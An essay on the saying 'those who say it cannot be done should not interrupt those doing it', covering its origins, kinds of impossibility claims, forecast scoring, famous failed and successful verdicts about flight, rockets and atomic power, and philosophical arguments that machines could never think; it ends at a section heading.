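# "It cannot be done": scepticism about technology and how far to trust it

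## The saying and the kinds of claim it is aimed at

"Those who say it cannot be done should not interrupt those doing it" is a popular American saying that people quote in defence of inventors and others attempting something hard. Doubters have sometimes been wrong, as when a leading astronomer and a leading newspaper both ruled out the aeroplane within weeks of its first flight. Enthusiasts, for their part, have made promises that came to nothing or came decades late. The argument between the two camps is now liveliest over artificial intelligence. How much trust a doubter deserves depends a good deal on what the doubter is claiming, since "it cannot be done" can mean at least five things, and events test them in different ways.

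### Where the saying comes from

The earliest known version is a joke in the New York humour magazine *Puck* of 24 December 1902. The joke is that change is now so fast that anyone who calls a thing impossible is forever "being interrupted by somebody doing it". Geng (2018), in *Ivanka Trump's Chinese proverb ahead of Singapore summit doesn't check out*, traced the saying for the fact-checking site PolitiFact with help from Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator. A Chicago periodical, *The Public*, reprinted the joke on 7 March 1903 with a credit to *Puck*, and Brandywine Books' *Don't Interrupt Me* reproduces that text.

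Other papers picked it up and reworded it. O'Toole's own article, reposted as *Those Who Say It Can Not Be Done, Should Not Interrupt Those* (2022), lists a variant that the American essayist Elbert Hubbard printed in May 1914. Hubbard disclaimed authorship, but a newspaper advertisement credited him with it the next year. The words "should not interrupt" first appear in March 1962, in an adult education magazine, as a joke in mock-Chinese English beginning "Confucius say". By 1974 supporters of solar energy were citing Confucius in a letter to a US Senate hearing, and in 1977 a Georgia newspaper called the line an old Chinese proverb. The modern wording, without Confucius, was in print by 3 November 1985, when the *Orlando Sentinel* quoted it from a sign in a workshop where prison inmates fixed up buses (Popik, *Those who say it cannot be done should not interrupt those who*).

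The playwright George Bernard Shaw is also often credited with the saying, and has been since at least 2004, when a book attributed it to him, but neither O'Toole nor Popik found any evidence that it was his. The most public use of the Chinese label came in June 2018, when Ivanka Trump tweeted the saying as a "Chinese Proverb" on the eve of her father's meeting with Kim Jong Un. WLRN's *After Ivanka Trump Quotes 'Chinese Proverb,' A Hunt For The Proverbial Author* (2018) describes a search through the *Analects* of Confucius and the Taoist texts that found nothing definitive. Geng suggests that somebody took the "Confucius say" joke seriously, which fits the dates well.

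The *Puck* version is a remark about the pace of invention, in which the doer interrupts the doubter. Sometime between 1902 and 1962 the saying also switched these roles and gained a duty, so that in the modern version the doubter ought to stop interrupting the doer.

So the modern saying makes two claims. One is about forecasting: people who say "it cannot be done" tend to be wrong. The other is about conduct: they should keep out of the way. Either could be true without the other. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge is unbuildable may still have noticed a weak joint in it, and a doubter who is quite right may have no business stopping people from wasting their own money. (When a doubter should speak up depends on who bears the cost of a failure, among other things, and not only on who forecasts better.)

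The wording also assumes that the doubter is wrong, since anything people are already *doing* can be done. In the autumn of 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and the brothers Wilbur and Orville Wright were all trying to fly. The Wrights succeeded and Langley did not, but an onlooker in October had only their attempts to judge by.

### Five meanings of "it cannot be done"

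Powered flight around 1900 provides an example of each meaning, and several come from Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer. People now remember him as the scientist who claimed to have proved that aeroplanes were impossible. His actual claims were more careful than that, but he was still wrong.

The strictest meaning of "it cannot be done" is that the thing would break a law of nature or of logic. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's* magazine in September 1901, gave the example of squaring the circle. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, and eventually proved that the problem, as they had posed it, has no solution. Flight in general breaks no such law, because birds fly, and Newcomb conceded that a model bird would fly too if it were no heavier than a real one and its wings moved the same way.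 He argued instead from a law of scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. From this he concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but it limits flying machines less than Newcomb thought. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can make up the difference by flying about 1.4 times as fast. The law also applies only to machines of the same design, and the inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could get round it by changing the design as the machine grew. Newcomb accepted the point in a later essay, the last in Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, and asked how anyone would combine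 the forces of ten thousand little machines.

Newcomb's main claim was that no known means would carry people through the air. In 1901 he wrote that a machine able to carry even one man required "some new metal or some new force". In the later essay he said more bluntly that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would carry men long distances through the air, and he thought this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. An old *Scientific American* article, *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, had similarly called flight "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" until somebody found a material strong and light enough. Such claims leave open the possibility that new means will be found. According to Today in Science History, a collection of scientific quotations, Newcomb wrote in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903 that people would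 quite likely discover natural forces in the twentieth century that would carry them between continents faster than a bird.

That reservation makes Newcomb sound wiser than the legend, but I would not want to rest a defence of his judgement on it.

The Wrights flew less than two months later with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. They needed no new force, and they did not need a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, one of the discoveries Newcomb had asked for. The writer Arthur C. Clarke later distinguished errors made when the facts were known (a "failure of nerve") from errors made because a decisive fact was still undiscovered (a "failure of imagination").

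Other doubters meant that flight would not happen by a given date. IFLScience quotes a *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 on Langley's latest crash. The editorial estimated, from the time birds had needed to evolve wings, that a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away. The Wrights flew 69 days later. One of the doubters was Wilbur Wright himself, who told an audience in Paris in 1908 that he had said to Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

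"It cannot be done" may also mean that a machine would lose money even if it worked. Newcomb doubted that flying from Boston to New York would be any faster or cheaper than taking the train. He noted that much of the cost of freight comes from loading and unloading, which flying does not reduce, and that a flying machine falls if its engine breaks, whereas a steamship stays afloat. The first flights did not answer any of these objections.

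Finally, some people say "cannot" and mean "ought not". In July 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague agreed not to bombard one another from balloons for the next five years. The ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* shows it in force from September 1900 to September 1905. The delegates feared that bombing from the air would work, so a successful demonstration would only have made their objection more urgent. The saying has also been used against objectors of this sort. Popik found a 1991 report of a sign in an abortion doctor's office with "should not be done" in place of "cannot be done".

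### What one success can settle

An impossibility claim, in the strict sense, is a statement that something cannot be done by anyone at any time. One success refutes it, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next attempt might work. People tried and failed to square the circle for thousands of years, but only a proof settled the question. A feasibility claim is a statement that something can be done, with no date attached. One success proves it, and no number of failures can refute it.

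Failures still count as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a feat is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and that if it is possible, each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the probability that it is possible drops from 50% to about 26%, and after fifty, to about 0.5%. More failures would lower the probability further but never to zero, while a single success would raise it to 100%.

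Events can show that an impossibility claim is wrong, but only a proof can show that it is right. Anyone who collects the claims that events have settled will therefore find only mistakes, however good the doubters were. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some cases are recorded.

A dated forecast, which says that something will or will not happen by a given time, does not have this problem, because it proves right or wrong when the date arrives. It can be wrong in either direction. The *New York Times* was too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright recalled a forecast that was too optimistic in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908. Two years earlier, three aviation pioneers working in France had predicted that somebody there would surpass the brothers' feats within three months.

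People take time to accept even a decisive success. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights partly because important scientists, including Newcomb, had already explained in print why such a thing was impossible. *Scientific American* conceded only in May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" of the brothers' claims, according to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The exact wording of a claim can also delay its refutation. Newcomb had written of "long distances", and the longest flight of 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds.

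### Base rates and scores

Most forecasts worth making fall between "certain" and "impossible", and base rates help in judging them. A base rate is how often something happens in a reference class, which is the set of cases the forecaster counts as similar. If it rains on three out of ten April days in a town, the base rate of rain for an April day there is 30%.

The hard part of predicting whether an invention will work is choosing which class of past cases to compare it with. Enthusiasts for flight chose the telegraph and the steamship, a class that included only successes. Newcomb saw this flaw and rejected the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He compared flight with problems that earlier generations had failed to solve, and held that almost none of these had ever been solved without the discovery of some wholly new agency. The *New York Times* compared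 flight with the evolution of birds. Each class gives a different answer, and later calculation cannot correct for a poorly chosen one.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, so a single hit or miss is very little evidence about anyone's calibration.

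The Brier score measures the accuracy of individual forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is also better, but the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

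Suppose that in 1900 three people had each estimated the probability of powered flight by the end of 1903. The probabilities are invented, and the log scores use natural logarithms.

| Stated probability | Brier score, if flight happens | Log score, if flight happens | Brier score, if it does not | Log score, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
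| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Flight did happen, so the enthusiast at 90% does best on both scores. The scores differ most for the extreme doubter. If the doubter had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier score would have barely moved, from 0.98 to just under 1.00, while the log score would have risen from 4.61 to 6.91. A claim that something is impossible, taken literally, is a forecast of 0%, which gets a Brier score of exactly 1 and an infinite log score if the event happens.

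Both rules reward honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950).

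Brier's worked example also shows why calibration alone is not enough. It rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecaster scored about 0.095. The gap between the scores measures what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate. (Brier's figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large because he counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately.)

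## Famous verdicts of impossibility that failed, and others that held

The best-known failed verdicts concern flight, rockets and atomic energy. In most of them, the doubter calculated correctly but started from a false assumption. Clarke (1962) collected many of these cases in *Hazards of Prophecy*, the opening chapters of *Profiles of the Future*, and later writers have borrowed heavily from his collection.

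### Newcomb's aeroplane that could not stop

Simon Newcomb's second argument against the flying machine, quoted less often than the law of scale, was about landing. In his October 1903 essay, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, he estimated that a flat wing ten feet square could carry a man if it moved at a few hundred feet per second. He then asked how the pilot would stop. Speed alone holds the machine up, so it starts to fall as soon as it slows down, and Newcomb knew of no inventor who had shown, even on paper, how to land one.

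Newcomb's premise about the size of the wing was wrong. The Wrights' 1903 machine had about 510 square feet of wing, five times as much as his example, and the wing was curved to give more lift than a flat plate. A larger wing needs less speed to stay up. The Wrights flew at roughly 45 feet per second through the air and landed on wooden skids in the sand.

In October 1905 the Wright brothers covered 24 miles in one flight, which ought to count as a long distance. Newcomb nevertheless reprinted his essay the next year in *Side-lights on Astronomy*, whose preface credits two magazines for the text, and he kept the sentence about a complete "demonstration". He may even have become more pessimistic. The magazine version, as quoted by Today in Science History, called flights between continents "quite likely", while the book calls them only "not impossible". In 1911, two years after Newcomb's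 death, the pilot Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* mentioned Newcomb's old verdict alongside the news.

Another astronomer, William H. Pickering, accepted that aeroplanes flew but saw no hope that, with the devices of the day, they could race a locomotive or a car. The power needed rises with the cube of speed, so if 30 horsepower gives 40 miles per hour, 100 miles per hour takes 30 × 2.5³, or about 470 horsepower. The arithmetic is correct, but engines soon improved. Air & Space Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* recalls John Alcock and Arthur Brown's non-stop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919. They averaged 118 miles per hour, with a following wind and about 720 horsepower.

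### Bickerton's energy calculation

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor who had taught Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, attacked "this foolish idea of shooting at the moon". Clarke reprints the passage, and its numbers are easy to check.

A projectile needs a speed of about seven miles per second, or 11,270 metres per second, to leave the Earth for good. At that speed, one gram has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.001 × 11,270², or about 63,500 joules (15,180 calories). Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton could name, yields less than 1,500 calories per gram. Even with nothing to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, so Bickerton concluded that the proposal was "basically impossible".

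Both figures are sound. The premise that fails, if the vehicle is a rocket, is that the explosive has to make the journey. A rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth and leaves the exhaust behind, so the energy of many grams of fuel can go into one gram of payload. (Clarke adds that nitroglycerine was a poor choice, since kerosene and liquid oxygen hold much more energy for their weight.)

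The American physicist Robert Goddard had published the right calculation seven years earlier, in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919). Each time a rocket burns away half of its remaining mass, it gains about 0.69 times the speed of its exhaust. Goddard assumed an effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet per second, so each halving adds about 4,850 feet per second. Reaching seven miles per second, or 36,960 feet per second, takes 7.6 halvings. The rocket must start out 2 to the power of 7.6, or roughly 200, times as heavy as what is left at the end. That figure ignores gravity and air resistance during the climb. Goddard calculated the effects of both, one stretch of altitude at a time, and arrived at 602 pounds at launch for every pound sent to "infinity", which is a large ratio but far from an impossible one.

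The editor of an online reprint of Clarke's chapter notes that Bickerton was discussing a giant gun, which fits the word "shooting". A gun is a different problem because the gas pushing the shell up the barrel has to move fast too. On a standard rough approximation, a gun loaded with nitroglycerine could never fire anything faster than about 6,100 metres per second, however large the charge. That is little more than half the speed needed. If Bickerton meant only guns, his conclusion was right, but his argument needed this extra step.

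Two Soviet probes disproved the verdict for rockets in 1959. Luna 1 escaped from the Earth in January, and Luna 2 struck the Moon in September.

In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons at launch for each pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton per pound. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he had chosen a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would spend most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. Because launch weight grows exponentially with the required speed, overstating that speed by a factor of about three was enough to make his answer a million times too high.

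### The New York Times and the rocket in a vacuum

Goddard had suggested sending flash powder to the Moon to prove that a rocket had got there, and the newspapers seized on the idea. On 13 January 1920 an editorial writer at the *New York Times* mocked him, writing that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react" and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Astronautics Now's *Robert H. Goddard Story* quotes the editorial at length.

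A rocket reacts against its own exhaust. The hot gas presses on the closed front end of the chamber and streams out at the back, and the surrounding air only hinders it. Goddard had tested this in 1915–16 by firing steel chambers in a vacuum and measuring the recoil, which was about as strong as in air. Goddard (1921) reported in *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, a reply to critics, that the reaction was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure. The verdict was therefore already out of date when it was printed, and the evidence against it was in the paper that the editorial writer was ridiculing.

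In the piece, the writer also conceded that if the rocket were fast enough before it left the atmosphere, "it may reach the moon". Most retellings drop this concession, but *The NY Times debacle* (2008), a post on the fan blog We Love Garrett Reisman, includes it. The writer would believe in a visible flash only "when it is done". Goddard had also tested visibility, by setting off tiny charges in evacuated tubes, and an observer 2.24 miles away could see the flash from 0.0029 grams with the naked eye. From this he calculated that a charge of 2.67 pounds on the dark part of the Moon would be just visible through a telescope with a one-foot aperture.

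The newspaper printed its correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 set off for the Moon. The editors wrote that it was "now definitely established" that a rocket can work in a vacuum.

Goddard was overconfident too. In 1919 he wrote that his theory and experiments settled every point that anyone could seriously question, and that only some preliminary experiments remained before a rocket could carry instruments to any altitude. His first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose 41 feet, and none of his rockets reached an altitude of two miles.

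### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". By then his laboratory in Cambridge was splitting nuclei with beams of protons. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the longer report in *The Times*, which shows that he was referring to those beams.

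Rutherford granted that a single reaction could release far more energy than the proton supplied. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, and the proton needs only a few hundred thousand. But protons and nuclei repel each other, and nearly every proton loses its energy in the target without hitting a nucleus. Even if one in a million protons succeeded, and each carried half a million electronvolts, the beam would return less than a twenty-thousandth of the energy put into it. Rutherford was right to call this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

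The conclusion about atomic power in general also assumes that the energy for every reaction has to be supplied from outside. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw a way around this that autumn. A reader commenting under the Backreaction post, citing Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says the idea came to him at a traffic light in Southampton Row in London. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and since neutrons have no charge, nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more and the process would sustain itself.

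Szilard did not know which element would do this. German chemists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech.

Rutherford's remark also became more categorical when it was reported abroad. Within two days, a cable report in New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), claimed that "experiments" had proved hopes of atomic energy were moonshine, without mentioning protons. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. If so, the speech is a poor example of bad forecasting, but it is hard to show that he privately believed the opposite of what he said in public, and the simpler reading is that he meant it.

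### Doers who doubted

Several of the people in these stories were both doubters and doers, though the saying treats them as separate groups. In 1901 Wilbur Wright expected the world to wait fifty years for flight, but he flew two years later. Goddard admitted in the notes to his paper that he had at first thought a rocket could reach at most 50% efficiency and an exhaust speed of 4,000 to 5,000 feet per second. He later measured 64% and nearly 8,000 feet per second.

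Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi, who went on to lead the team that ran the Chicago reactor, dismissed the chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. On the scores set out earlier, that forecast gets a poor 0.81 (Brier) and 2.30 (log). But ten per cent is well above zero, and Fermi thought it high enough to spend the next years finding out. Szilard had nearly given up. In December 1938, after years of trying the wrong elements, he wrote to the British Admiralty that it need not keep up his secret patent on the chain reaction. He withdrew the letter when he heard about uranium.

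Doubt of this kind seems to have done little harm to the work. Wright, Goddard and Fermi all held opinions that could be quoted as blunders, but they kept running experiments that might change their minds.

### Clarke's two failures and his first law

Clarke called a mistaken verdict a failure of nerve if the decisive facts were already known, and a failure of imagination if they were not. If Bickerton meant rockets, his was a clear failure of nerve, since the answer had been in print for seven years. The astronomer Richard Woolley made the same mistake. Reviewing a book on rockets for *Nature* in 1936, he dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable" and rejected the book's comparison with the aeroplane as misleading. Twenty years later, as the new Astronomer Royal, he told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge", a year before Sputnik was launched.

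The second half of *Hazards of Prophecy* illustrates the failure of imagination with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to determine it from the dark lines in starlight. Astronomers already knew about these lines when Comte wrote, and lacked only an explanation for them.

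Clarke puts Rutherford in this second group too, because fission was unknown. That is only half convincing, since Szilard worked out the principle of the chain reaction within weeks, from facts that Rutherford also had. Newcomb is also hard to place. Clarke calls his mistake a failure of nerve, but also writes that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, and a person who does not understand the facts hardly has them. In a talk of about 1970, Clarke used "failure of imagination" for a British engineer who saw no need for the telephone, although the telephone already existed. The two labels describe past mistakes well enough, but they are little help in making a new forecast, because a forecaster cannot tell whether a decisive fact is still missing.

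Some of Clarke's examples are not claims of permanent impossibility. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the war, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years". The Soviet Union flew a missile with that range in August 1957, nearly twelve years later. Whether that counts as "many" is debatable, but Bush's advice to leave such rockets "out of our thinking" turned out to be bad.

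Clarke's first law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is "almost certainly right", and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Newcomb was 68 in 1903, Rutherford 62 in 1933 and Bickerton 84 in 1926, so the law fits the cases it came from. But Clarke jokingly defined "elderly" in physics and astronautics as over thirty. By that standard, Szilard was elderly at 35, when he thought of the chain reaction, and so was Goddard at 37, when his paper came out. A more serious problem is that Clarke derived the law from a list of mistakes. To find out whether such scientists are "very probably wrong" when they call something impossible, we would also need to know how often they have been right.

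Clarke also held that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". No event could refute this, because whenever something remains undone, one can reply that nobody wanted it enough.

### Quotations that are invented or doubtful

Some of the most popular entries in these collections are not real. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, is supposed to have said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. A search published in 1940 in the *Journal of the Patent Office Society* found no sign that he had, and in his official report for that year he celebrated a rise in patents. The line appeared as a joke in the British magazine *Punch* in 1899.

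Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for perhaps five computers, but nobody has found a source from that time. IBM's explanation is that people have garbled a remark his son made to shareholders in 1953, about a sales trip on which the company had expected five orders for a new model and got eighteen.

Other quotations are real but were altered in retelling. The engineer who saw no need for the telephone was William Preece of the British Post Office. In Clarke's version, he says that the Americans need the device and the British have plenty of messenger boys. Preece's evidence to a parliamentary committee in 1879 was milder. He thought reports of the telephone's use in America were a little exaggerated, and said that Britain had more messengers to call on. Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, complains that Rutherford's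 sayings also "alter with time and country" and lose their context. The changes tend to make a doubter sound more absolute, because people have little reason to repeat a qualified doubt.

### Verdicts that held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since. The most common design is a wheel with weights that swing outwards on the way down and inwards on the way up, which is meant to give the falling side more leverage and keep the wheel turning. But after a full turn every weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has done no net work, and friction has used up some of the wheel's energy.

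The verdict against perpetual motion has survived serious tests. In his 1903 essay, Newcomb marvelled at a newly extracted substance, evidently radium, that gave off heat with no visible source and seemed to "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". Physicists later found that the heat came from a store of energy in the nucleus that runs down. In the 1980s, the American inventor Joseph Newman sued the Patent Office over a machine that he claimed put out more energy than it took in. The National Bureau of Standards tested it in 1986 and measured less energy coming out than going in under every condition it tried.

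Believers in perpetual motion machines have cited Newcomb's mistake in their favour. *Historical Perspective*, an essay on a website devoted to an eighteenth-century perpetual motion wheel, recounts how he argued "with clarity and scientific rigor" against human flight. The comparison overlooks that Newcomb was denying people could do something birds did every day, while no one has ever seen a machine or an animal that runs without a source of energy.

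Cold fusion was harder to rule out, because no law of nature forbids nuclei to fuse at low temperatures. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a palladium electrode in heavy water was producing more heat than chemistry could explain, and attributed the heat to the fusion of deuterium. Physicists objected that such fusion gives off neutrons. One watt of it would release nearly a trillion per second, enough to endanger everyone in the room, and Fleischmann and Pons had reported only some tens of thousands. Other laboratories tried the experiment, and most found neither the heat nor the neutrons. A panel of the US Department of Energy concluded that November that there was no convincing evidence of a new nuclear process. A group of laboratories funded by Google tried again for several years and reported in 2019 that they had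 found no evidence of cold fusion either. The doubters had a calculation, as Bickerton did, but they also had experiments that supported it.

Even people famous for being wrong about what was impossible were sometimes right. In the 1901 article Newcomb also sided, correctly, with the scientists who had called it absurd to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky over Texas, an experiment that Congress paid for and enthusiasts defended. In the later essay he called it futile to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell, because no known substance would withstand the pressure outside, and no one has yet flown one. Rutherford pointed out in 1936 that physicists could now make gold, but only in minute quantities and out of platinum, which cost more, and nobody has yet made gold this way at a profit. The usual lists of what experts said could not be done omit all three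 remarks.

### What a book of blunders leaves out

In a hypothetical example, inventors bring 1,000 schemes to a panel of experts, and 50 of the schemes would work. The panel rejects 900, including 20 of the workable ones.

| | Would work | Would not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reject | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Experts accept | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A book of famous blunders drawn from this panel would have 20 entries, all of them true. Yet 880 of the 900 rejections, or 97.8%, were correct. Those are left out because few people want to read about machines that experts correctly said would not work. Somebody could also compile a book of 70 broken promises from the second row of the table.

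The figure of 97.8% slightly overstates the experts' skill, because most schemes fail and anyone who rejected all 1,000 without reading them would have been right 95% of the time. Better evidence of skill is that 30% of the accepted schemes work, against 2.2% of the rejected ones. But the panel still rejected 20 of the 50 good schemes, or 40%, which could be a very serious mistake if one of them was as important as the aeroplane.

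Suppose a second panel rejects only 25 schemes, 20 of which would have worked. 80% of its rejections are wrong, as Clarke's first law would predict, and the book of its blunders also has 20 entries. A reader who has only the book cannot tell the two panels apart. To do that, somebody has to record every forecast before the outcome is known, including the dull ones, and later count how many were right.

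## Arguments that machines could never think

Readers can test a sceptic's argument without waiting for the outcome, by checking each premise. Since the first computers, philosophers, logicians and linguists have argued that no machine could think or understand language, and some set out their reasoning in enough detail to check. Machines have since done many of the things in dispute, which refutes some of the arguments but in other cases refutes only a prediction that the author drew from the argument.

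### Turing's reply to "a machine can never do X"

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One group, which he called "arguments from various disabilities", held that a machine would never do some particular thing. His examples included having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

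People seldom gave a reason for such claims, so Turing guessed at one. A man has seen thousands of machines in his life. Each was ugly, did one narrow job and was useless for any other, so he concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from small storage, which keeps a machine from varying its behaviour much. Until shortly before Turing wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

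The doubters had generalised about machines from a sample of looms, clocks and steam engines. Turing's reply removes this support for their belief but does not show that the belief is false, since a bad sample can still lead to a true conclusion.

Machines now learn from experience and use words. Turing connected the claim that machines can do nothing new with Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything". He thought the evidence she had supported her view but did not show what later machines might do. The claim has been hard to defend since 2026, when Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found an algorithm that overturned two standard assumptions of computer science.

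The claims that a machine could never fall in love or enjoy strawberries are different, because no behaviour would settle whether the machine felt anything. Turing suspected that many of the "disabilities" attributed to machines were really claims about consciousness, and nothing built since 1950 has confirmed or refuted those claims.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought he had a proof, which starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. These are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any such system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence, usually called *G*, that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system proved *G*, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove *G*, which is what *G* states,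 so *G* is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned that a machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence *G* that the machine cannot produce as true but that a person can see is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind. An engineer can add *G* to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with its own *G*. The same happens if the engineer builds in a procedure for adding such sentences for ever.

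The argument combines Gödel's theorem, which is not in dispute, with a weak premise, that a person can see that *G* is true. A person can see only that *G* is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a mind that was a machine could not prove its own either. Before Lucas's paper came out, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put a related objection to him, that people may be machines, but inconsistent ones.

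Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than "set policies", and later argued that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives the obvious reply that having to assume we are consistent does not make it true.

Paul Benacerraf raised another objection to Lucas's argument in 1967. To write down the *G* for your own mind, you would need to know the rules your mind follows, and these may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. He concluded that Lucas had established at most that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or any system that does is beyond human understanding. In 1951, Gödel himself had concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

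The shortest reply to Lucas, published by C. H. Whiteley in 1962, uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody infers that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. Turing had made much the same point eleven years before Lucas. He wrote that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer correctly has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine, and that some other machine may be able to answer it.

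The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books and gave it a new form in the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that some formal system *F* captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so *F* is sound, and so is *F* with the added assumption "I am *F*". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But by Gödel's theorem the larger system cannot prove it, even though that system is supposed to be me. This contradiction means that no such *F* exists.

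The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the faulty premise is "I know that my reasoning is sound", which he argued leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mind is a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only their "unassailable" conclusions matter, but McDermott thought he had left "unassailable" far too vague. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), also found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorem. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) attributes the whole family of arguments to misinterpretations of what Gödel proved.

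Lucas made no prediction about how well machines would perform, so no machine has refuted him, and none could. He granted that machines might one day outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and he called the question they could not answer "niggling". If a very complex machine did answer its Gödel question correctly, he wrote, it would "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". So even if his proof were sound, it would give no reason to expect a computer to fail at any useful task.

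### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

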